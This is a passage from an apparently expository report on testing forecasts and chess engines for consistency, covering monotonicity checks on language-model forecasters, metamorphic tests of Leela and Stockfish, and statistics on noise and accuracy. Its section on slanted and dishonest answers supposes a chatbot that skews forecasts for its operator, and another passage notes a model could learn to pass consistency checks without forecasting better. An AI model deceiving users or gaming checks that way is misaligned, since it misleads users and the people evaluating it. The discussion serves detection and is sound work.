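Averages also don't show how often individual answers would be out of order. If the ordinary forecasters' answers were equally spread in both groups, a randomly chosen three-month forecast would exceed a randomly chosen six-month forecast nearly half the time, excluding ties. The same is true of a language model that ignores the deadline, if its answers vary between sessions.

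The superforecasters' result is impressive because none of them saw both periods. Tetlock and Gardner infer that they considered other possible periods unprompted, in effect asking themselves the questions together. Mellers and colleagues list sensitivity to region, time and quantity among the skills superforecasters acquired, and note that they also made finer distinctions between probabilities. Those finer distinctions probably help, because someone who rounds to the nearest 20% would report both 15% and 24% as 20%. Superforecasters also worked in teams, where a teammate may have asked about the longer period.

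Assad's regime lasted until December 2024, so the outcome was "no" for both periods. The Brier score of the group averages is 0.164 for the ordinary forecasters and 0.040 for the superforecasters. One regime is too little evidence to rank anyone, but the example shows how much two pairs of forecasts can differ while both pass the check.

### Models that see every outcome at once

In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues send a language model one prompt for each Kalshi event. The prompt lists all the possible outcomes and asks for a probability for each, along with a three-sentence rationale. The 1,367 events in their main evaluation had 72,136 outcomes, or about 53 per event. The standard instructions require numbers between 0 and 1 and forbid the model to invent outcomes, but they don't mention how the probabilities should be ordered.

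Some events contain chains of outcomes in which each implies the next, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $220,000 and above $200,000. For 21 models and model settings, Yang and colleagues calculated a logical chain score, the share of neighbouring pairs whose probabilities were in the right order. They averaged the score across events, so an event with one short chain counts as much as an event with a long one, and a score of 0.930 doesn't mean that exactly 7% of all pairs were inverted.

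| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.999 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.990 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.962 |
| GPT-4o | 0.930 |
| o3-mini | 0.930 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.911 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 0.901 |

The other 14 scored between 0.973 and 0.998. GPT-5's shortfall from a perfect score fell from 0.038 to 0.001 as it reasoned more. But reasoning doesn't guarantee a high score, since Grok-3-Mini and o3-mini are also reasoning models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

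The scores probably overstate the models' ability to keep forecasts in order, because the prompt also included each outcome's last trading price on Kalshi. Traders can profit from an inversion, so prices tend to be in order, and a model could score well by copying them. The models did adjust the prices. For a football match in which the market price implied a 74% chance of a Real Madrid win, GPT-4o answered 70% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 79%. But small adjustments to a list that is already in order will usually leave it in order.

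A researcher could measure the effect of the prices by calculating chain scores for the prices themselves and for forecasts made without them. Yang and colleagues already ran forecasts without prices for a sample of 100 events, to study accuracy. They report chain scores only for the models and don't separate the effect of the prices.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the chains. False chains would often have caused correct forecasts to count as errors, so they can't have affected the results much, given that GPT-5 reached 0.999. Chains that Gemini missed are a bigger concern. Questions that differ only in a numerical threshold are the easiest to recognize as chains, so they may make up most of the test. They are also the easiest to answer consistently, as the students showed with the mile times.

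Yang and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as each team winning a championship, added up to 1. All the models scored between 0.993 and 0.996, including Grok-3-Mini. The models that had trouble with order therefore did as well as the rest on this check, possibly because they sometimes treated thresholds as mutually exclusive, reading "above $200,000" as "between $200,000 and $220,000". If so, the probabilities in their inverted chains should add up to about 1, which would be easy to check in the stored forecasts.

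These scores are not directly comparable with o1-mini's failure rates when asked questions separately, because the models, questions and measures all differ. Andrews and Sarkar provide stronger evidence that asking questions together helps. They changed only the number of questions per prompt, and GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared.

### Testing both ways

A tester should ask the same model the questions in each chain both separately and together, with the same background information each time. Tversky and Kahneman's designs suggest adding an intermediate version that scatters a chain's questions among unrelated ones in a single prompt. If a model fails in separate sessions but passes when the questions are scattered, it can recognize the relation without help once the questions are in the same prompt. A model that passes only when the chain is laid out in order needs the relation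 pointed out.

Which failure rate matters most depends on how people will use the model. The joint rate matters most for a tool that always produces a full series of forecasts, and the separate rate for a chatbot, because different users ask about different dates and nobody compares the answers. Tversky and Kahneman similarly argue that testing separate groups may give a more realistic picture of people's everyday judgement, because physicians, judges and political analysts usually concentrate on one event at a time.

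Asking about 2028 and then about 2030 in the same chat falls between asking the questions separately and asking them together. The model has its first answer in context and will probably fit the second to it, so if 0.40 was too high for 2028, the forecast for 2030 may be too high as well. Asking about 2030 first could produce a different pair of forecasts that also passes the monotonicity check. A tester can measure this effect by asking each chain of questions in both orders.

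With any of these methods, the tester should check the gaps between forecasts as well as their order. The calculation applied to Assad is useful here. It divides the probability added by the longer period by the probability that the event hasn't happened by the end of the shorter one. A result near zero is worth checking unless there is a reason for the risk to disappear.

A model's answer to a single question may reflect the arguments for and against the event more than the deadline, and a reader can't tell from that answer alone whether it does. A forecast of 40% for the bridge opening by 2028 looks equally reasonable whether the model would have said 30%, 41% or 60% for 2030. A question that includes a cause, such as whether a strike will delay the bridge, needs a companion question about a delay for any reason.

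For deadlines, the user can instead ask for the probability that the bridge first opens in each of several periods that don't overlap, plus the probability that it opens later or never. As with bands of a quantity, adding up the periods before each deadline gives forecasts that never fall as the deadline gets later. The user can then judge whether each period's probability makes sense. If a model puts 40% on the period up to the end of 2028 and 1% on the following two years, the user can see the 1% and ask for the reason.

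## Order and equality tests on chess engines

The number that a chess engine gives a position to show who is winning can't be checked later the way the bridge forecasts can be once 2030 is over. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of slides on chess data, points out that engines are far stronger than every human player even on ordinary computers. The result of a game shows whether an engine played well overall, but not whether it scored one position in the middle correctly. Even so, a beginner can see that some pairs of positions should get the same score, and that in other pairs one position should score at least as high as the other.

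Software testers call this lack of a known right answer the oracle problem, because an oracle is whatever tells them if an output is correct. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) notes that comparing outputs with expected ones isn't always practical. Metamorphic testing gets around this by changing an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checking for that effect. Wayne, in *metamorphic testing*, points out that the expected relation can be an inequality as well as an equality. For example, a search engine should never find more results after the user adds a filter. Fluri and colleagues describe their consistency checks as a form of metamorphic testing, and a monotonicity check is the kind that uses an inequality.

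### Four equality rules for Leela

The best-known chess failures come from Fluri and colleagues' tests of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with search. Leela scores a position from −1 (a loss for the player about to move) to 1 (a win), with 0 for a draw. The researchers tested four rules:

- If a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the score.
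- If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the score, because only pawns and castling make direction matter.
- If White and Black exchange set-ups, and the turn to move passes to the other side, each player should inherit the other's chances.
- If a player makes the move that Leela recommends, the score should stay nearly the same, because it already assumes best play.

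After a move, "the same score" means the same number with the opposite sign, because it is now the opponent's turn. All four rules require two scores to be equal or nearly equal, and none requires one position to score higher than another, so they test invariance, not monotonicity.

For three of the rules, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. The board rule needs positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 at random, each with the same four pieces for both sides. They compared seven rotated or reflected versions of each position and recorded the largest difference. Leela searched 400 nodes per position, which is enough for superhuman play. A node is roughly one position that the engine examines while looking ahead.

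| What changed | Positions | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large differences are rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. In one published example, taken from a real master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, the estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate.

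Many of the small differences after recommended moves may be harmless, because some drift in the score is unavoidable as the game goes on and the result becomes more certain. Fluri and colleagues estimate this drift at about 1/N when N half-moves (turns by one player) remain, or 0.05 when 20 remain, and don't count drift of that size as a failure.

The high rate for rotated boards also needs careful interpretation, because taking the largest of several differences raises the rate and random positions without pawns are unlike the games Leela learned from.

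### More search and a better search for failures

More search made Leela more consistent. The table shows the results for recommended moves.

| Nodes searched | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |

Increasing search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut the number of differences above 0.05 to a third and the number above 0.25 to less than a sixth. Fluri and colleagues found that failures fall in nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales as search increases. If that line continued, cutting the number of differences above 0.05 by another factor of ten would take about 80 times as much search.

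Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare failures, so the researchers also searched for them with a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random boards without pawns and measured how much Leela's score changed when each board was rotated by 180 degrees. It kept the boards with the largest changes, swapped pieces between pairs of them, altered the results slightly, and repeated this for up to 20 generations before starting over. Each run covered 50,000 positions, with Leela searching 1,600 nodes.

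| Method | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic algorithm, three runs | 8.5–8.9% | 0.9–1.2% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.08–0.2% |

The genetic algorithm found fewer small differences than random sampling but many more large ones. Fluri and colleagues report a gain of up to nine times, from 0.01% with random sampling to 0.09% in the first run. These percentages represent about 5 and 45 positions, so the ratio is imprecise. One run also found a difference above 1, which random sampling at this search level never did. The algorithm's percentages don't measure how often Leela errs in ordinary use, because it chose the boards for their errors.

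### Stockfish and language models

Fluri and colleagues repeated the four tests on two versions of Stockfish, which searches differently from Leela. One version evaluates positions with a neural network, and the older one uses rules written by experts. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the number of nodes each version searched until it scored about evenly against Leela in at least 1,000 games. The neural version needed about 81,000 nodes and the older one about 4.1 million.

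Both versions of Stockfish failed each of the four checks on some positions. Differences above 0.25 occurred in 2.8% to 5.1% of cases for the neural version, depending on the check, and in 1.2% to 1.7% for the older one. Both ranges are above Leela's, but the two engines score positions on different scales. Stockfish reports a certain win once its confidence is high enough, while Leela does so only after finding a forced checkmate, so Stockfish's differences are larger.

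Surprisingly, the Stockfish version with the cruder evaluation was more consistent than the other. Its extra search seems to be the reason, because its inconsistency rates rose to between 4.4% and 12.4% when the researchers cut the search to 81,000 nodes. Engines of equal playing strength can therefore differ in consistency.

Language models do much worse on rules of this kind. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score 500 positions without pawns and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model scored only 10.6% of the pairs within 300 centipawns of each other (three pawns, or about the value of a knight). The models often labelled legal rotated positions as illegal.

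The average difference between scores would have hidden most of these failures, because it leaves out every pair on which a model refuses to answer. For one model, only 32 of the 500 pairs had two ordinary scores. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the share of consistent pairs. They kept only pairs that Stockfish scored roughly consistently, so the failures can't be explained by positions that engines also score inconsistently.

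On four other tests, such as exchanging the players or describing the position in words, the models ranked the same by consistency as by accuracy, except in the top two places. Consistency may be a better guide to accuracy among language models, which differ widely in how well they judge chess positions, than among engines of equal strength.

### Replacing a piece with a stronger one

The order test in chess comes from Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023), who applied metamorphic testing to Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions. Most of their relations are equalities like those for Leela. The exception, which they call "better", requires that a player's score not fall when one of that player's pieces is replaced by a stronger one. This has the same form as a monotonicity check, although no event implies another. The tester knows which position should score at least as high without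 knowing the correct score for either.

Méndez and colleagues report what they consider non-negligible deviations for every relation. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reran the experiments with the original code and got similar results. They confirm that "better" produces very few violations and is the least effective of the relations at exposing inconsistencies.

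For comparison, the relation that swaps the players failed on 30.9% of positions at the strictest setting and 10.5% at the loosest. A pair fails only if the difference between its scores exceeds both a limit in centipawns and a limit relative to the size of the scores. The relative limit is there because a difference of 100 centipawns matters less between 1,000 and 1,100, which both mean a won game, than between 50 and 150, which mean a slight edge and a comfortable one.

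Order tests tolerate larger errors than equality tests, so the results don't show that Stockfish handles order well and equality badly. Chess players conventionally value a queen at nine pawns, a rook at five and a bishop at three, so turning a rook or bishop into a queen should raise the score by about four to six pawns. An error of a pawn or two will rarely reverse a difference that large. Two equivalent positions should get the same score, so even a small error shows. Forecasts for widely spaced dates are also easy to keep in order, because their probabilities should be far apart.

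A more sensitive order test would make a smaller improvement to the position. For example, it could restore a player's lost right to castle when the king and rook are on their original squares. This can't hurt the player, who can always decline to castle, and the right is often worth only a fraction of a pawn.

### When a queen is worse than a rook

The "better" relation has exceptions because of stalemate, a draw that occurs when the player to move has no legal move and isn't in check. A queen is more likely than a rook to cause stalemate by accident.

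The most famous example is the Saavedra position, named after a Spanish priest in Glasgow who found the winning move in 1895. White has a king on b6 and a pawn on c6, Black has a king on a1 and a rook on d5, and White moves next. In the notation below, K is a king, R a rook and Q a queen, + marks a check, and = shows what a pawn becomes on reaching the last rank.

1. c7 Rd6+
2. Kb5 Rd5+
3. Kb4 Rd4+
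4. Kb3 Rd3+
5. Kc2 Rd4
6. c8=R Ra4
7. Kb3

White now attacks the rook on a4 and also threatens checkmate with Rc1. Black can't stop both, so White wins.

Almost any player would make a queen on move 6. Black would then reply 6...Rc4+, attacking both the white king and the new queen. If White moves the king, Black takes the queen on c8. If White plays 7. Qxc4, the black king has nowhere to go because the queen covers a2 and the white king covers b1 and b2. Black isn't in check, so the game is a draw. If White promotes to a rook instead, 6. c8=R Rc4+ 7. Rxc4 leaves a2 uncovered, so Black has to play 7...Ka2 and White mates with 8. Ra4.

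After White's sixth move, replacing the rook on c8 with a queen changes a win into a draw. An engine that scored both positions perfectly would violate the "better" relation.

If a player's rook or bishop becomes a queen and the new position is legal, the player can usually still force any result they could force before. The exceptions are when the opponent runs out of legal moves without being in check (stalemate) and when the player needed the old rook for castling. Otherwise the relation can be proved, because the player can move the queen as if it were still the old piece, and the opponent gains no new moves since the queen attacks every square that the old piece attacked. The proof doesn't work for a knight, because a queen can't copy its jumps.

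In practice the exceptions should be rare, since a side with several mobile pieces or pawns is seldom close to stalemate. Similarly, the winner of a US presidential election almost always has a major party's nomination, but this isn't guaranteed. There are so few violations that a tester could check each one by hand, and would need to, because the exceptions might account for a large share of them.

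### Whether unequal scores are faults

Fluri and colleagues treat a large difference between the scores of equivalent positions as proof that at least one score is wrong. Martin and colleagues conclude that the differences in Stockfish's scores are "not a bug, but a feature" of how engines search.

Their main criticism of the original study is that Stockfish searched to a depth of only 10 half-moves, or five moves by each side. All four titled players they interviewed said this was too shallow for any purpose, and some wanted a depth of 30 for serious work. Many of the positions were also random or came from chess problems.

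Greater depth alone didn't help, as violations of the player-exchange relation on the original positions became more common at depths of 15 and 20. But on 21,000 positions from games on the website Lichess, one of the symmetry relations failed only 3.4% of the time at depth 20, averaged across the limits. Failures were close to zero when the limit was more than 30 centipawns.

Martin and colleagues also let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each. For every position, they found a depth beyond which the violations stopped. But agreement at many depths in a row doesn't guarantee agreement at the next. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish's scores for the original and mirrored versions were close enough to count as agreeing at every depth from 12 to 19. At depth 20, it gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns in the original and Black an advantage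 of 2.17 pawns in the mirrored version. The scores disagreed again at depths 22 and 24, then agreed from 25 to 30, where the published graph ends.

Stockfish lists the legal moves in an arbitrary order before it knows which are good. It then uses what it finds while examining the early moves to help decide which later ones to examine closely and which to skip. Reflecting the board changes the order, so the engine explores different lines. To test whether this caused the difference in score between a position and its mirror image, Martin and colleagues changed Stockfish's source code to list the moves in matching order for both, and counted how often the difference disappeared completely.

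| Positions | Differences removed at depth 10 | At depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.4% | 10.0% |
| Lichess games | 64.5% | 4.9% |

Move order is clearly the main cause at depth 10, but the evidence is weaker at depth 20. Move order explains about half of the cases at depth 20 if a remaining difference of less than 0.4 pawns also counts as removed. Some of the largest differences arose because Stockfish found a forced checkmate in one position and missed it in the other, and matching the move order resolved roughly half of those. Martin and colleagues can't explain the remaining cases, about 2% of the random positions and 0.2% of those from Lichess. They suspect that in many of them one side is winning so easily that the exact score hardly matters.

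A chess engine's static evaluation is the score it gives a position without looking ahead. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Color Flipping*, a bug-free static evaluation should give the same score to a position and its color-flipped twin, but search results may differ because a small change in move order can lead to larger differences.

Debian's *evtest.c*, a source file from the chess engine Crafty last changed in 2009, makes four versions of a position by flipping and mirroring the board, and prints an alert unless all four static scores match exactly after adjusting for the change of colors. In *testing eval*, a 2011 forum discussion among engine programmers, one participant wrote that a test of this kind had caught "a ton of bugs over the years". Unequal static scores are therefore a sign of a programming error, whereas unequal scores after a search may occur even when the program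 works as intended.

That doesn't make both scores right. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so a score of 0.3 is an estimate, much like a forecast of 0.40 for the bridge. Two equivalent positions have the same true value. If their scores differ, replacing both with their average lowers the mean squared error whatever that value is, just as 0.35 for both dates beat the inverted bridge forecasts. If the scores differ by 0.5, the error falls by 0.0625.

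Fluri and colleagues are therefore right that unequal scores contain an avoidable error, whatever its cause. But this doesn't show that the engine would have played a worse move, since it may choose the same one in both positions. Avoiding the error by scoring a second version of every position also takes computing time that the engine could use to look further ahead. Martin and colleagues expect that forcing a consistent move order would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. Leaving the inconsistency alone is a reasonable choice for someone who wants an engine to win games, but a commentator or a player preparing an opening has more reason to care, because they rely on the score of a single position.

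Move order also can't explain all of Leela's failures. With a single node, Leela does no search, so move order can't matter, yet its score changed by more than 0.25 after 11.2% of its recommended moves. Those differences came from the neural network itself, and search removed most of them.

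## What the check costs and what it can show

An order check on forecasts takes little more computing than the forecasts themselves, whereas testing chess engines for consistency takes a lot. A Brier score for a question about 2030 can't be calculated until the end of 2030. Experts could give an opinion sooner, but they may be worse forecasters than the model. An order check needs neither outcomes nor experts, because comparing two answers is enough to prove an error.

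New questions also take little work to write. Changing 2028 to 2029 in a well-written question produces another nested question, and so does changing a threshold from 20% to 15%. The tester must check that the resolution rules still match, but doesn't have to learn anything about the question's subject.

Testing a model on past questions also avoids the wait for outcomes, but Paleka and colleagues see two problems with it. If it isn't clear what a model's training data contains, the model may already have seen the answers, and some subjects lack suitable past questions, as pandemics did before 2020. An order check on questions about the future avoids both problems.

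### What testers have spent

Fluri and colleagues paid OpenAI less than $2,000 for their forecasting and bail experiments together. The forecasting experiments used 1,220 questions, including 250 for the monotonicity test. Two models each answered those 250 questions nine times, for a total of about 4,500 answers. The chess experiments with Leela took 73.5 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or just over nine days if all eight processors in the cluster ran without a break.

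Prices vary widely between models. Paleka and colleagues estimate that 49 calls to GPT-4o mini cost about $0.02, assuming about 600 tokens (word fragments) of input and 600 of output per call. At that price, a thousand chains of five questions would cost about $2. Because OpenAI's o1-preview was much more expensive, Paleka and colleagues tested it on only 50 groups of questions per check, instead of 500.

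Web searches and repeated runs make the check more expensive. Yuan and colleagues started with 1,587 test questions and added related questions for all their checks, bringing the total to 11,472. They ran a forecaster with web search ten times on each question, producing almost 115,000 forecasts.

In a small test, the biggest part of the work may be having someone confirm that the questions are nested. At two minutes per chain, reading 50 chains takes 100 minutes.

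### Neighbouring pairs and tolerances

A chain of n questions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but n − 1 comparisons are enough to check them all. If no forecast is lower than the one just before it, none can be lower than any earlier one. For a chain of eight dates, seven comparisons check all 28 pairs.

This shortcut stops working if the tester ignores small drops. Suppose the tester allows drops of up to 0.05, and a forecaster gives 0.50, 0.46, 0.42, 0.38 and 0.34, starting with the innermost event. Each drop is 0.04, so every neighbouring pair passes, even though the last forecast is 0.16 below the first. The arbitrage metric has the same problem with its usual cut-off of 0.01. Each neighbouring pair scores less than 0.002, but the first and last forecasts score 0.027 as a pair.

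Comparing each forecast with the highest one so far solves the problem for a fixed tolerance, and still takes only n − 1 comparisons. In this example, the highest forecast so far is always 0.50, so the drops from it are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. Three of them exceed the tolerance.

### How often chance produces an inversion

Testers allow small drops because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose two nested events are equally likely, and a model's answers to each question vary around the true probability with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the variation is independent and normally distributed, the difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points. An inversion of more than 10 points then occurs by chance about 8% of the time.

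Averaging four answers to each question halves the standard deviation of the difference, to about 3.5 points. An inversion of more than 10 points then occurs by chance only about 0.2% of the time. In a test of 500 such pairs, that is about one inversion, compared with about 39 from single answers.

Published Brier scores give an idea of how much real forecasters vary. If s² is the variance of a model's answers to the same question, averaging N independent answers improves the expected Brier score by:

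improvement = s² × (1 − 1/N)

When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search, its Brier score improved from 0.1517 to 0.1417. Dividing the improvement by 0.9 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation between runs of about 10.5 percentage points. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another system that searches the web, gives a score of 0.1140 for the average of ten forecasts, compared with 0.1182 for single forecasts in one comparison and 0.1199 in another. These scores imply a standard deviation of 7 to 8 points.

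The table shows how often chance would produce an inversion of more than 10 points between two equally likely events.

| Standard deviation of each answer | Single answers | Averages of four | Averages of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |
| 7 points | 16% | 2% | 0.07% |
| 10 points | 24% | 8% | 1% |

Some forecasters vary much less when asked again. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a language model make three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance came from differences between the responses, and only about 4% from differences between repeated forecasts for the same response. This variation also differs between questions, so a tester should measure it on the model and questions being tested.

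Random variation explains a large part of the GPT-5.1 forecaster's inversions. Averaging ten runs cut the average drop in its chains by 53%. In the tests without web search, which also repeated questions, random variation explained much less, so separate searches may be adding to the variation.

Noise probably doesn't fully explain the drops, though. If the model's long-run average answers were always in order and the noise followed a normal distribution, averaging ten runs should have cut the drops by at least 68% (1 − 1/√10). The actual cut was smaller, which suggests that some of the long-run averages are out of order too. Occasional extreme answers could also be responsible, because averaging spreads their effect over ten runs without removing it.

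An inversion caused by chance is still an error for the user who receives it. Checking single answers therefore shows what users will experience, while checking averages shows whether the model's usual answers are out of order. Averaging requires more answers, and halving the noise takes four times as many.

### Errors that leave the order intact

An order check is weak because it rules out only half of all possible pairs of forecasts, while an equality check rules out nearly all of them.

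Longer chains are harder to pass by luck. Five forecasts picked at random have a 1 in 120 chance of being in the right order. But real forecasters don't pick at random, and even a poor one will usually give a much higher probability to an event that is obviously much more likely.

Suppose a model's answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. The model will put two equally likely events in the wrong order half the time. The rate falls to 24% if the true probabilities are 10 points apart, and to 0.2% if they are 40 points apart. A chain that jumps from 2027 to 2035 may therefore pass even if both forecasts are badly wrong. Closely spaced dates produce more inversions, but most will be small, so the tester needs more repeats to tell them from noise.

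The check also misses any error that distorts every forecast in a similar way. Suppose the right probabilities for the bridge are 0.15 by 2027, 0.40 by 2028 and 0.55 by 2030. All the forecasters in this table pass the check.

| Forecaster | By 2027 | By 2028 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.20 to every probability | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Halves every probability | 0.075 | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| Moves every probability halfway to 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
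| Always says 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Some equality checks also miss faulty forecasts. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always says 50% passes their checks on negation and rewording. The conditional-probability check catches this forecaster because it requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both. Here the product is 0.25 but the forecast for both is 0.50, which scores 0.069 on the arbitrage metric, about seven times the cut-off.

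*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) uses sums and differences of probabilities that should come to zero. A constant answer of 0.5 fails any of these that adds more terms than it subtracts. One such sum can turn an order check into a stronger test with just one more question. For the bridge, the extra question is whether it will first open in 2029 or 2030:

P(by 2028) + P(in 2029 or 2030) − P(by 2030) = 0

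With the extra question, someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0. The question would also have been useful in the experiment on the Assad regime. The ordinary forecasters' answers for three and six months were in order, but they would fail the stronger test unless the same people also gave about 1% for months four to six.

Simple order checks become less informative as models improve. When Yang and colleagues showed models all the outcomes at once, most did so well that their scores barely differed. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 strongly violated monotonicity much less often than GPT-3.5-turbo, but strongly violated Bayes' rule, which links four probabilities, nearly as often. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complicated checks could keep exposing errors even in much better models.

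If a model answers 500 randomly chosen pairs without an inversion, the tester can be 95% confident that the model inverts fewer than 0.6% of pairs of that kind. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of question, or to pairs chosen because they are likely to cause inversions.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Consistency checks would be more useful if they predicted accuracy. To find out whether they do, Paleka and colleagues measured the correlation across forecasters between average violation on each check and Brier score on questions that had since resolved. A correlation near 1 means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate, while near 0 the check is little help in predicting accuracy.

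| Check | Forecasting sites, arbitrage metric | News, arbitrage metric | Forecasting sites, frequentist metric | News, frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence (the order rule) | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| But (the order rule with the extra question) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
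| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

On the arbitrage metric, violations of the order rule account for about 26% of the variation in Brier scores on the forecasting-site questions (a correlation of 0.51, squared) and about 4% on the news questions. Violations of the conditional-probability rule account for about 85% on the forecasting-site questions and 50% on the news questions. Adding the extra question to the order rule raised the correlation in three of the four columns.

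The And check also uses inequalities, and it did better than the order rule in every column, so the order rule's weak results aren't simply due to its being an inequality. The conditional-probability check may do best because it requires a forecaster to judge how one event affects another, which is also part of forecasting well.

Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested only a few forecasters, which may not represent future ones. They list 15 combinations of model and prompt, and excluded any with a Brier score worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get. With 14 forecasters, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.82, and a correlation of 0.21 has one of −0.36 to 0.67. Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no relationship between the order rule and accuracy. For the conditional-probability check, the intervals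 are about 0.76 to 0.98 and 0.29 to 0.90. The true uncertainty is greater, because several forecasters used the same model with different prompts.

They also caution that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so any test of general ability might predict accuracy. For comparison, they correlated the Brier score with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The correlation was 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Both figures are slightly higher than those for the order rule, so exam results would have been at least as good a guide to which model forecasts best. The conditional-probability check predicted accuracy clearly better than the exam did.

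A correlation across forecasters also doesn't mean that making one of them more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to agree better across negations and rewordings. After four rounds, its failure rate on the order rule fell from 10% to 0% on the news questions, but its Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.202. They warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

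### Slanted and dishonest answers

Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could help detect lies, assuming it is easier to give consistent answers when telling the truth. Lawyers use the same idea in cross-examination when they ask a witness about the same evening in several ways and look for contradictions.

For an order check to detect lies, the model's honest forecasts must usually be in order, or the lies won't stand out. The dishonesty must also affect some questions in a chain more than others, by enough to reverse the order of two forecasts.

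A consistent slant does not meet the second condition. Suppose the bridge's builder runs a chatbot that doubles the odds it reports for the bridge opening by each date. If its honest forecasts would be 0.15 by 2027, 0.40 by 2028 and 0.55 by 2030, it gives 0.26, 0.57 and 0.71. These are still in order, so its violation is zero on every measure, as an honest forecaster's would be.

Asking about 2029 or 2030 might expose the slant. If the chatbot doubles the odds there too, its honest forecast of 0.15 becomes 0.26. Its forecasts for "by 2028" and "in 2029 or 2030" then add up to 0.83, although it gave only 0.71 for "by 2030". But a chatbot that based every answer on the same false story, such as that construction is ahead of schedule, would say 0.14 and pass this test too. Only outcomes, or someone who knows the true state of construction, could expose the false story.

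An uneven slant is easier to catch. Suppose the builder's contract has a penalty for finishing after the end of 2028, and the chatbot raises only its forecast for that date, from 0.40 to 0.60. The unslanted forecast of 0.55 for 2030 is now lower than the forecast for 2028, so the check finds an inversion of 0.05. If the chatbot had raised the 2028 forecast only to 0.54, still below 0.55, the check would have found nothing.

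The check can detect smaller slants if the later question asks about a date just after the sensitive one. If the honest forecast for the end of January 2029 is 0.42, any slant of more than 2 points at the end of 2028 creates an inversion. Small slants still take many answers to detect. A slant of 5 points would create an average inversion of 3 points. If single answers have a standard deviation of 7 points, the tester would need about 59 answers to each question for an inversion of that size to reach the usual cutoff for a one-sided test at the 99% level.

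An inversion is also weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest forecasters produce many of them. Suppose a model slants 5% of the pairs in a test, and 40% of the slanted pairs and 20% of the honest ones fail the check. Then only about one in ten failed pairs would be slanted.

A monotonicity check can also flag accurate forecasts if publishing them influences events. Suppose investors would abandon the bridge if they saw a low forecast for 2030. A published forecast of 0.30 could then prove accurate because it drove them away, while a forecast of 0.40 for 2028, published on its own, might not deter them and could also be accurate. The two forecasts are inverted, but each is right in the situation that results from publishing it. Fluri and colleagues say that their method isn't suited to such forecasts without changes, because it puts the questions to separate copies of the model in parallel.

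Comparing topics would be more informative than finding a single inversion. The tester could ask about the builder's bridges and similar bridges by its competitors, using the same dates and wording, and compare how often the forecasts fail the check. A higher failure rate for the builder's bridges would justify a closer look, although the chatbot might simply have more conflicting information about them. The tester should also compare the forecasts themselves, because much higher probabilities for the builder's bridges than for its competitors' may reveal a slant even when no chain contains an inversion.

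## Repairing forecasts that are out of order

A monotonicity check shows that two forecasts conflict but not which one is wrong, so anyone who needs to use them has to decide how to change them. For the bridge forecasts of 0.40 by 2028 and 0.30 by 2030, there are four simple repairs. The table gives the total squared error of the two forecasts for each possible outcome.

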